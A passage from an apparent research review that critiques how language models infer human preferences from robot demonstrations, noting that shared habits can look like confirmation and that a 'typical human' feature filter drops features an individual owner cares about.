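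The clarification prompt also requires one or two clarified commands that refer to visible objects, so the model cannot answer that a detour means nothing. Suppose demonstrators A and B both go left out of habit, a laptop is on the right, and both say "Be careful." The model may well conclude that they want to avoid the laptop. B's demonstration would then seem to confirm the interpretation of A's, although both demonstrations reflect the same habit and the same model interpreted them.

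Merker and colleagues' filter is more directly biased towards common preferences. They prompted the model to judge whether a "typical human" would consider a feature necessary, and to answer no if this was unclear. Most people don't mind how close a robot arm passes to a bowl, but the owner of an heirloom bowl does. The filter would remove distance to the bowl as a feature before the robot could ask about it. The test of the filter was also fairly easy, because the task description already mentioned that the cup was fragile and that a person was standing next to the table.

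Neither group compared the model's judgements with those of a varied set of people, so their results don't show how often the model and the demonstrators have the same biases. The engineer can check this for one household by giving the owner the list of features the model removed. This takes a minute with the eight features in that experiment, but an image has thousands, so the owner would need the edited scenes or similarity questions to find the mistakes.
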